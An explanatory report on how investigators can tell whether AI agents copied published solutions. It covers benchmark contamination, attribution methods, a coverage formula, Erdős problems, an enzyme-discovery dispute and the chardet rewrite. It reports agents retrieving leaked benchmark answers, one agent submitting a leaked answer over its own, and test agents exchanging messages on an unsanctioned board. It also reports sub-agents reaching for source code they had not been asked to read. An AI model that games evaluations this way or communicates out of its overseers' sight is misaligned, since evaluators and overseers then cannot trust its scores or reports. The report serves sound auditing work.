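Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro under the strict harness. If the harness had broken something that every agent needs, Opus 4.6's score should have dropped too, so retrieved solutions are the most likely reason for Opus 4.8's loss. However, Opus 4.8 may also use documentation and forums legitimately more often than Opus 4.6 does, and the harness blocks those as well.

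Some fixes may also have reached the agent despite the seal. Jain calls the proxy a "best-effort control", and an agent could in principle download a later release of a library, with the fix already in it, from an approved registry. Software installed on the test machine can also reveal information. In one task about a bug in the command-line tool jq, the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that somebody had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the fix. The model may also have remembered some fixes from training. Any of these would make the agent look less dependent on published fixes than it was.

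The 63% is less certain than the two scores because it depends on a model's judgment. Jain reports no comparison with human reviewers and doesn't mention giving the auditor the published fixes, a step that made CAISI's reviewer models much more reliable. But the conclusion would hold even if a fifth of the auditor's findings were wrong, because retrieved fixes would still account for about 44 points of the score, three times the loss.

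The rates also depend on the setup. Agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Jain's team used copies of the test environments from before SWE-bench removed future commits. Agents today would have less chance to find fixes in the history.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because its own model, Composer, competes with other companies' models and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But Composer had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro, a result Cursor wouldn't want to invent.

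### Eleven flagged answers from Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran a much smaller version of this test when it corrected a published score. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require browsing the web. In March 2026, an improved system for detecting cheating flagged 11 answers as "unintended solutions", all from a setup in which one agent delegates its research to others. Anthropic updated its list of blocked sites to remove the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

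The eight correct answers are good evidence that the agents didn't need the leaks for those questions, but they don't show whether the agents used the leaks the first time. The three failures are harder to interpret because agents in this setup get about 13% of questions wrong. If these questions were of average difficulty, one or two of the 11 would probably have failed on a rerun even with the leaks in place.

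In Anthropic's best single-agent result, the improved system flagged three answers. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A rerun estimates what the agent can do without the leak, while marking the answer wrong ensures that the agent gets no credit for a leaked one. If reruns had produced correct answers as often as they did for the other 11, two of the three would have been correct.

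### Blocking a source of leaked answers

The same problem affects agents that answer general questions by searching the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks. They checked whether each agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

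The estimated overall rate was about 3% of questions. It was about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult academic questions, about 1% on SimpleQA, which has short factual ones, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the leaked one and submitted the leaked one. This is unusually direct evidence of use, because the log contains the answer the agent would otherwise have given.

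When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the questions where the agent had found a leak, accuracy fell by about 15%. They included these questions whether or not the agent had answered correctly, which avoided the bias of rerunning only successes. If the drop was 15 percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about half a point.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, the accuracy of Perplexity's Deep Research agent fell on the GPQA questions for which agents had retrieved a leaked copy. Agents had done no better on those questions than on the rest, possibly because the questions were harder than average, so that comparison alone might have suggested that they ignored the leak.

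Blocking one site leaves copies available on others, and the simple check of web addresses would miss those too. Blocking all searches removes a lot of legitimate help. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and most of that gain had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in these tests, so the 3% doesn't apply to them.

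### Three kinds of leak in medical tests

The 2026 medical study by Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and separated three kinds of contamination:

| Type | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Search results whose addresses point to the benchmark or to a site that hosts such questions |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer |
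| Explicit answer leakage | The question and its correct answer |

The researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. Only finding explicit answers consistently helped the agent. At any given turn, an agent that had found the answer was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach its first correct prediction as one that hadn't, depending on the benchmark. Finding the benchmark's name or the question's context often made no difference or was associated with worse results. A log entry that points to a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent benefited from it.

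A jump in accuracy after an agent finds a leaked answer can overstate how much the agent needed it. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the agent's current prediction was correct 7.7% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 89.7% just after. But the researchers counted a missing prediction as wrong, and an agent in the middle of its research often hasn't made one yet. With search switched off, the same agent answered 89.0% of all MedQA questions correctly, so most of the 82-point jump probably reflects when the agent answered rather than any need for the leaked answer.

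Google's Gemini Deep Research also found answers that it mostly didn't need. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

The study's main estimate is that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, so those answers could have added at most two points. The rest may reflect a difference in difficulty, since the comparison assumes both groups of questions were equally hard. A sealed rerun of the same questions wouldn't need that assumption.

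### When removal exaggerates dependence

A sealed rerun can also make an agent look more dependent than it is. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test with a fixed library of documents for each question. The researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, so the agents could still search but could not confirm the correct answer by searching.

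All six models did worse with the reduced library than with no search tools. On average, the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the reduced library. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. It had scored about 73% with ordinary web search, so an investigator who compared only the two search conditions would estimate a removal effect of 65 points, whereas web search had raised its score by 28.5 points over having no tools. These figures are only a rough guide because the web and the library are different search systems, but the difference between the two estimates is large.

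The researchers' explanation is that agents often search to confirm guesses they have already made. They traced each query to where its main information first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own hypotheses, and the share rose above 60% in the later stages of a search. When the supporting pages were missing, the agents seem to have abandoned correct guesses and followed misleading documents. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which required models without tools to commit to their best guess but asked search agents for rigorous research across many sources.

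When a search returned supporting evidence, the model used it in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, with rates from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. An agent might use a complete solution much more often than these pieces of evidence for difficult questions.

An investigator can guard against this by adding a third condition in which the agent has no search tools. If the agent does much worse with a sealed search than with no search, the seal is probably causing some of the failures. The investigator could also change the source instead of removing it, by serving a copy of the tabkit fix with `16379` in place of `16381`. The agent would still find the supporting page it was looking for, and if its patches then contained `16379`, it almost certainly got the number from that copy.

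### Measuring a source's influence on the text

Repeating a task takes a lot of compute and may produce completely different text. *Context attribution* keeps the original answer and measures how likely the model would have been to write it without a given source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to find the sources that caused a model to write a statement, whether or not those sources support it.

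Let *R* be the text under investigation, *Q* the request and *C* the context. If *C*∖*s* is the context with source *s* removed, the effect of the source is:

*D* = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C*∖*s*, *Q*)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing `16381` with the tabkit fix in its context and a one-in-a-million chance without it. The fix then makes the number 500,000 times as likely, and *D* is about 13.1. If the model is equally likely to write the number with or without the fix, *D* is zero, and the number probably came from another part of the context or from training.

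Removing one source at a time fails if the context contains two copies of the solution, because the agent can still read the other. ContextCite removes many random combinations of sources and fits a simple model that gives each source a score. Some combinations leave out one copy and some leave out both, so each copy should get part of the credit. In one example, it needed only 32 combinations to score 98 sentences.

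This would be an excellent test for a copied passage, because it examines the words the agent wrote and doesn't require the model to generate a new answer. But the investigator needs the exact context and a way to get the model's probabilities for a chosen text, which many commercial services don't offer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models that answered questions and summarised articles, so its reliability on long agent runs is less clear.

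Later methods address the steps between a source and an answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) traces answers to both documents and parts of the model's own reasoning. If the reasoning already contains the solution, the method may attribute the answer entirely to the reasoning, and the investigator then has to trace the reasoning back to the page. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's run into user messages, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and memory, and attributes the agent's actions to these parts. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lets an auditor ask about one aspect of an action, such as where a value came from. It returns the relevant sources and the steps that connect them to the action, which is close to what an investigator of copied code needs.

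### Testing citations by removing evidence

Many systems add citations only after a model has written its answer, so the model may never have used the cited pages. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes each sentence of an answer together with a record of its evidence. The record identifies the tool call and the piece of evidence, and classifies the sentence as a quotation, a condensed version or an inference. (*TRACER* is unrelated to Hagar's TRACE and to the paper on keeping tool results.)

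A record written at the time can still be false, so the researchers tested the records in their training data. For each citation, they deleted or masked the cited evidence, kept the rest of the run, and evaluated the answer again. If the answer and its citations stayed the same, they discarded the record. After this and several other checks, they kept 14,183 of 23,655 runs, or about 60%.

This filter's strictness suits training data better than an investigation. An agent might have copied from a page when another page contained the same text. Removing only the first page would then change nothing, and the filter would discard a true citation. An investigator should remove all copies of the text at once before deciding that the source didn't matter.

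One of the paper's examples shows that a plain list of tool calls can be misleading. An agent had to work out when a manufacturer in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. It called tools to describe the picture, read the text in it and search Google. No sentence in its answer cited the text-reading tool, and a later version of the agent skipped that tool and still answered correctly.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a verified record doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. The model that wrote their training records had already seen the correct answers, so it could have chosen evidence to fit them. A citation from TRACER is better evidence than an ordinary one, but it still needs a removal test if somebody disputes it.

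## What it shows when no retrieval is on record

The tests in the last section need a suspected source in the log. Sometimes an answer matches a published solution, but a search of the whole log finds no trace of that solution. The agent's developer may then claim that the agent worked independently. How strongly the empty search supports that claim depends on *coverage*, the probability that copying, if it had occurred, would have left a record that the investigator would find.

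### How much an empty search lowers suspicion

Suppose 1,000 answers match published solutions, and agents copied 500 of them. With coverage of 0.9, the investigator finds a record of copying for 450 of the copied answers and none for the other 50. The 500 answers that weren't copied have no such record either, so 550 answers have none. About 9% of those (50 of 550) are copies.

To turn this into a formula, let *p* be the probability of copying before anybody searches the log, and let *c* be the coverage. The agent copied and left no findable record with probability *p*(1 − *c*), and it didn't copy with probability 1 − *p*. Those are the only ways to get an empty search, so:

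*P*(copied | no record) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

The table gives the result for several values.

| Coverage | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

If coverage is zero, an empty search doesn't change the odds of copying. If coverage is 0.9, an empty search divides those odds by ten, which is enough to dismiss a weak suspicion but far from enough to dismiss a strong one. *p* should reflect all the evidence except the log, including how unusual the match is. If an answer contained the tabkit typo `16381`, we might set *p* at 99%, and an empty search with coverage of 0.9 would lower the probability of copying only to 91%.

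The formula assumes that an agent that copies nothing always leaves a clean log, but some of these agents open the published fix only to compare it with their own. If one in five did this, the 9% in the example would rise to 11%, because a clean log would be slightly weaker evidence of honest work.

### Building coverage from the routes

Coverage is hard to guess as a single number. It is easier to list the routes by which an agent could copy, then estimate how often copying takes each route and how often the investigator would catch it there. The figures below are invented.

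| Route | Share of copying | Chance of catching it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches and page fetches | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Shell commands | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Training memory | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.72 |

If *p* is 0.5 and a search of the records finds no retrieval, there is still a 22% chance that the agent copied. Training memory accounts for about 12 of those 22 percentage points, shell commands for 8 and the web for 2. Perfect web logging would therefore lower the chance of copying only to 20%, while perfect shell logging would lower it to 15%.

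Whether the 12 points for memory belong in the total depends on the accusation. If the agent is accused of looking up the answer during a test, only the other 10 points count. If the dispute is about whose work the code is, a solution the model reproduced from training matters as much as one it downloaded.

An investigator can measure the chance of detecting each copying route with a planted test. A colleague has 20 agents copy a solution through shell commands, mixes their logs with ordinary ones, and counts how many the investigator finds. If the investigator finds 12, the estimate is 60%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Across that range, the result in the example would vary only from 19% to 25%. The share of copying done from memory affects the result more. For a famous old bug, that share might be 40% instead of 15%, which would raise the result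 to 33%.

### Routes that a web-search log misses

Developers often produce a list of web searches when somebody questions an answer. None of the following routes would appear on it.

| Route | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Package installs | The newest release of a library already contains the fix | Shell log, installed version, network proxy |
| Repository history | A later commit or a tag leads to the fix | Shell log, a copy of the starting repository |
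| Files left in the environment | An old build folder holds a working version | Shell log, a copy of the starting disk |
| Text from the user | Somebody pastes a hint into the prompt | Full transcript, including the starting prompt |
| Messages between agents | Another agent passes on the answer | The other agents' transcripts, shared folders |
| Training memory | The model saw the fix during training | Training data, reruns without tools |

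A package install can give an agent the solution, but it looks harmless in a log because agents need packages for ordinary work. Suppose an agent that has to fix tabkit runs `pip install tabkit`, and Python's package registry sends the newest release, with the bug already fixed. The agent then opens `site-packages/tabkit/parser.py`. An investigator could easily overlook that entry because the file the agent has to repair is also called `parser.py`. The investigator can check the date of the installed release. If it came out after the fix, the agent had the solution on its disk.

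An agent can search a repository's history without using the network, so even a complete proxy log would not record it. Composer found its fix this way. An investigator who has a copy of the starting repository can check after the run whether it contained the fix. For tabkit, the command `git log --all -S '_keep_tail'` lists every commit that added or removed that name, on any branch or tag. Git may also hold commits that no branch or tag leads to, and those need a separate search. If the fix isn't in the repository, the agent can't have copied it from there, however poor the shell log is.

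The same approach works for leftover files if someone saved a copy of the disk before the run. A text search will miss a solution inside a compressed archive or a compiled program, so a failed search for `_keep_tail` is good evidence that the solution wasn't in a plain-text file, but only weak evidence that it wasn't elsewhere on the disk.

Text from a user never appears in a tool-call log, because no tool fetched it. This became an issue in January 2026, when two amateurs used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a divisibility problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), some people mistakenly thought that one of the AI's outputs relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would mean the AI had not solved the problem by itself. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched that the AI had solved it by itself, which helped to settle opinion.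 The complete prompts would be better evidence than even Tao's word, because anyone could check them for the observation.

Agents can also pass each other text through unintended channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July incident at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The test agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Any agent that posted there could have supplied another agent's answer, so an investigator would need all of their transcripts as well as the board itself. Wijk and colleagues noted gaps in their earlier data and returned to OpenAI in mid-August, partly to get more complete transcripts.

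Coverage depends on finding the relevant entry as well as having the records. The METR team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team considered a manual analysis infeasible in the time available and found AI agents unreliable at this kind of work. The team noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". An investigator who relies on a model's reading of the logs should therefore lower *c*, even without reason to suspect the model of hiding anything.

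### Fixes that a model remembers

Copying from training memory is the hardest kind to check for. The model reads no file and calls no tool, so even a perfect record of its context window contains no evidence of the copying. We know this happens because OpenAI reported that models from three companies have reproduced published fixes when prompted.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tried to detect memory by giving models too little information to solve a task. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of a bug report, without any code or file names, and asked which files the fix would change. They used all 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 500 from five other popular Python projects in a collection called BeetleBox, and 159 from SWE-rebench, which adds newer tasks over time. The results for Claude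 3.5 were:

| Tasks | Named every file in the fix | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

Claude 3.7 had similar results. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the SWE-bench tasks in training, because the models did much worse on other well-known projects.

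The first column probably exaggerates the difference. In that column, Claude 3.5 did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox, compared with 1.7 times in the second. The two columns would be identical if every fix changed only one file. They are far apart on BeetleBox, which suggests that many of its fixes change several files, making it harder to name them all. When the researchers also supplied a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file for 83.6% of the SWE-bench tasks and 87.2% of the January SWE-rebench tasks, so it no longer did better on SWE-bench by that measure.

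A large gap remains when the models had only the bug report, and memory is a good explanation for part of it. But a model that knows which file to change may not know what the change is. It might have learned the layout of a project such as Django without remembering any particular fix. The study is therefore decent evidence that models know these projects from training, but weaker evidence that they can write the fixes from memory.

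Other researchers have searched training data directly for the tasks. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a study of StarCoder, an open model whose training data outsiders could search. The study found duplicates of 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or about 53 of the 500. The model could therefore have learned those tasks, but the duplicates don't show that it could repeat them. For most commercial models, only the company can search the training data.

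An investigator without access to the training data has two other checks. If somebody first published the solution after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned it in training. In the invented example, that would lower the 22% to about 12%. If the solution is older, the investigator can ask the same model for the passage with no tools, no repository and none of the original conversation. If the model then writes `_keep_tail` and `16381`, it must have learned them in training. A failed attempt doesn't rule out that the model reproduced them from training in the original run, because the wording of the prompt affects what a model reproduces. The same problem arises with the AI rewrite of the Python library chardet, because the older code was public.

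### Google's study of 700 Erdős problems

Mathematicians have investigated whether models recall solutions from their training data more openly than most software developers have. Erdős posed thousands of problems in his papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one professional looked online for a solution and didn't find it. An agent that solves an open problem may therefore be repeating an old paper that nobody connected with the question.

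From December 2 to 9, 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the mathematics agent that later took part in First Proof, on the 700 problems then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians narrowed these to 27 candidates, and specialists decided that 13 correctly addressed the intended problem.

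The next step, finding out whether the solutions were new, was the longest and hardest. The specialists searched the literature and consulted outside experts when they were unsure. They later sent the solutions privately to more experts, and after publication they added corrections from readers. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to four, and every reduction came from further study of the literature, not from an error in the mathematics. The team warns that four is an upper limit because somebody may still find an older source. A formal proof checker would not have helped, since a copied proof is just as correct as an original one.

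Reports of the study give different totals. An earlier version of the paper counted five new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, and the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still repeats those numbers. The version of February 5, 2026 has four and nine, as does Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Problem 935, about products of consecutive whole numbers, moved from the first group to the second.

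After publication, the mathematics enthusiast Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction for 935 was the same as one he had posted on November 20, 2025, in a comment on the page of a nearly identical problem. The comment had been online for 12 days when the Aletheia runs began. The team found from the agent's logs that it had not opened that page, and the comment was newer than the model's training data. The team therefore moved 935 from the new solutions to the category "Independent Rediscovery", for correct solutions that people later found in earlier work.

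The four problems in that category show how much the age of a source matters when the log is clean.

| Problem | Earlier solution | What the log check found | Could the model have learned it in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 | A question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | No direct copying | Yes |
| 659 | A nearly complete argument in a 2014 blog post | The agent did not open the post | Yes |
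| 935 | Van Doorn's comment of November 2025 | The agent did not open the page | No |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | The agent did not open the paper, but often mentioned its sequel | Yes |

Problem 935 is the strongest case for independence, because the log shows that the agent did not retrieve the page, and the date means it could not have remembered it. The agent may still have relied on older work, since the team says experts know the argument well and a graduate student could produce it as an exercise.

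For problem 659, Aletheia's solution covers a case that the blog post doesn't discuss, so at least that part probably came from somewhere else. Problem 397 is harder to judge. It asks whether certain products of binomial coefficients are equal only finitely often, and Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof-checking system, later found the same family, which is essentially the one in the Chinese test. It may be the easiest family to find, or both models may have learned it from the same test question, and we couldn't tell which from either model's search history.

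In 1089, the log records no retrieval but does contain evidence of memory. The agent never opened the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly mentioned a 1983 sequel with two of the same authors and a very similar title. By the team's definition this still counts as an independent rediscovery, yet Feng and colleagues call it a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing knowledge from its training data without crediting the source. They acknowledge that the log check cannot establish everything the word "independent" implies in the category's name.

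Aletheia itself identified the other five of the nine known solutions in the literature. Its answer to problem 333 repeated an argument from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman and named the paper only in the last line. Without that line, the answer could have passed for original work. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who also co-wrote the Aletheia study, posted a proof for the same problem, which he and a friend had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper, and Barreto acknowledged the mistake.

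Checking logs this way also requires knowing which source to search for. The team could search for Sheffer's blog post (the source for 659) only after somebody had found it. For the four solutions that still look new, nobody knows the source to search for, so an investigator would have to read every page the agent opened and judge whether it contained the idea. Even when the source was known, the logs didn't always show whether a model had copied it. A different Google model proved a stronger version of problem 75 with essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper, without citing it. The team had difficulty auditing the logs and couldn't tell whether the model had rediscovered the proof or plagiarised it. They eventually dropped the question because the problem turned out to contain a mistake.

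### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

The Erdős sources were public, but in September 2026 a biologist raised the possibility that an AI system had drawn on unpublished work he had given it.

On September 23, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system contains a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a repeating DNA pattern. This resembles the arrangement behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody has shown that the new system can edit genes. According to Anthropic's account, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent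 then noticed the repeating pattern.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published this work, but it had used Claude regularly for three years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", and he worries that Anthropic used his material to train later versions of Claude.

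Anthropic denies this. In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and it claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. NDTV also says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

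The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. Both groups were describing something that exists in nature, and Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Two competent searches of the same data could well find the same pattern. Anthropic's denial, if accurate, rules out the route that worries Mestre most. But Anthropic is the accused party, and outsiders can't check its denial without the company's records.

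| Question | Record that would help answer it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Mestre's text enter Claude's training data? | The training data, and a list of where it came from | Anthropic |
| Did Anthropic's staff see his conversations? | The access log for user conversations | Anthropic |
| Did a person or a note point the agents to the pattern? | Every prompt, note and message the agents received | Anthropic |
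| Did an agent find his work online? | The transcripts of all 950 agents | Anthropic |
| What had Mestre written, and when? | His dated conversations with Claude and his drafts | Mestre, and possibly Anthropic |

The training data is the most important of these. Mestre could give an independent auditor distinctive phrases, private labels and mistakes from his drafts to search for in the model's training data. A match would show that his text had reached the model, but it would not prove that the text led to the discovery. If the search found nothing, Anthropic's denial would be much stronger, provided the auditor had the complete data and the search could also recognise reworded versions of the drafts. The privacy settings on Mestre's account would show only whether he had allowed Anthropic to train on his conversations.

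The agents' transcripts could show whether the solution reached them by one of the other routes. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the exact prompts they used, so outsiders can't yet tell how specific the instructions were. The most revealing entry would be the first mention of the repeating pattern. If the agent remarked on the repeats just after printing the DNA sequence, it probably found them in the data. If it looked for repeats beside this particular enzyme before opening the sequence, or used one of Mestre's unpublished names, the investigator would have good reason to suspect an earlier source.

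Anthropic could also repeat the search with an older model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen group found the RNA molecules. If the older model noticed the pattern too, Claude would not have needed Mestre's drafts to find it, though his group could still have found it first. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at biology.

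## A disputed case: the AI rewrite of chardet

The transcripts from another 2026 dispute, over the Python library chardet, are public, unlike those behind Anthropic's enzyme discovery. Chardet detects the character encoding of text and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim ported it from Mozilla's C++ detector and released the first version in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the LGPL.

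Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library in 2015, but its LGPL licence was an obstacle. On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which chardet's *Changelog* (2026) described as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". The MIT licence lets people reuse code in almost any product, including closed-source ones. Blanchard had made the rewrite in five days with Claude Code.

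Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected on GitHub. He argued that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they had "ample exposure" to the original code, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well, but replied that measurements showed the new code was independent. The plagiarism checker JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one. He also said he had "started in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree", but his own transcripts later contradicted part of that claim.

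### Access and clean rooms in copyright law

Under US law, a program infringes copyright only if its author copied from the earlier work and took enough protected expression to make the two substantially similar. Writing similar code independently is not infringement. Copyright owners rarely have direct proof of copying, so they usually show that the other side had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. "Access" is broader here than in an investigation of logs, because a reasonable opportunity to see the work is enough. For public code, that is close to what we have called availability.

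Programmers use *clean-room* development to show that whoever wrote the new code had no access to the original. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that specification. Compaq cloned the IBM PC's BIOS this way in 1982. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) cites Computer Associates v. Altai (1992), in which an appeals court held that a rewrite made this way did not infringe. Before comparing the programs, the court excluded elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements.

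The law doesn't require a clean room. Blanchard points to Sony v. Connectix, where the developers copied Sony's code during development. The court still found fair use because the finished product contained none of it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used to apply an "inverse ratio" rule, which let a copyright owner show less similarity when the proof of access was stronger. It dropped the rule in Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin (2020). Under the old rule, a transcript of Claude reading chardet's source would have reduced the similarity Pilgrim had to show in those courts. Now the transcript could help him prove copying, but exposure alone, the core of his objection, isn't enough. He would still have to identify protected expression in the new code.

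### Each time Claude reached for the old code

Blanchard published the design document and the plan with its commit history, and later a timeline of every session with full transcripts. In a post called *Everything Claude Saw*, he lists the times Claude read or tried to read the old source.

| Date and task | What Claude read | Who asked for it | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25, brainstorming | Nothing; Blanchard refused the requests | Nobody | Nothing |
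| February 25, encoding eras (two sessions) | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| February 25, training data | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Encoding-to-language mappings and character tables |
| February 26, benchmarks | `__init__.py` from two old versions | Nobody directly; Blanchard wanted a speed comparison | Parameter names and defaults |
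| February 27, compatibility | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, in full | Nobody | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names, and the behaviour of an old parameter |

During the brainstorming session, a sub-agent tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of the old repository, then to list the folder with a shell command. Blanchard refused both requests. He then moved the new repository to a folder away from the old one, and Claude stopped looking for the old one that way.

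The first file critics noticed was `charsets.py`, which contains character-set metadata. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, found a reference to it in the public rewrite plan a day after Pilgrim's objection. Blanchard had written the file for version 6.0.0, and he told Claude he wanted the new classifications to match it. There is little doubt that Claude used the file, because the log contains both the file and an instruction to reproduce its contents.

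The new code also contains material from the two training-data files. Blanchard told Claude to use the information in `languages.py` but not to copy its code. The old and new versions contain identical character substitutions, such as replacing a curly quotation mark with a straight one. Blanchard argues that these are facts, since a curly quotation mark has only one correct substitute in an encoding that lacks it. The match alone is therefore poor evidence of copying, but the transcript shows where Claude got the substitutions. According to git, Blanchard made all 31 commits to the first file and 14 of the 17 to the second, so most of this material was his to reuse.

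The benchmark session matters least, because Claude needed to know how to call the old versions and a drop-in replacement has to accept the same calls anyway.

The February 27 session is the most serious. Blanchard wanted the new version to accept some old parameters, and Claude's sub-agents chose on their own to read how the old code handled them. They fetched all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, which includes parts of the design inherited from Mozilla. Blanchard concedes that the whole file was in Claude's context window while it wrote code, but he may be conceding too much. If only the sub-agents read the file, the main agent would normally have received just their reports, so an investigator should check the transcripts to see which agent wrote the compatibility code.

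The order of events helps Blanchard here, because Claude had written and committed the detection engine on February 25, so a file it read two days later can't be the source of that engine. The later read could still have influenced changes made between February 27 and the release. Claude read the February 25 files on the same day it wrote the engine, so the dates alone don't show which came first. An investigator would need to compare steps within the transcripts.

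### How complete the list is

Blanchard says that Claude never opened the files containing the old detection code: the probers (which each test for an encoding), the state machines and the frequency tables. If the transcripts are complete, this is strong evidence that Claude didn't retrieve that code during the rewrite.

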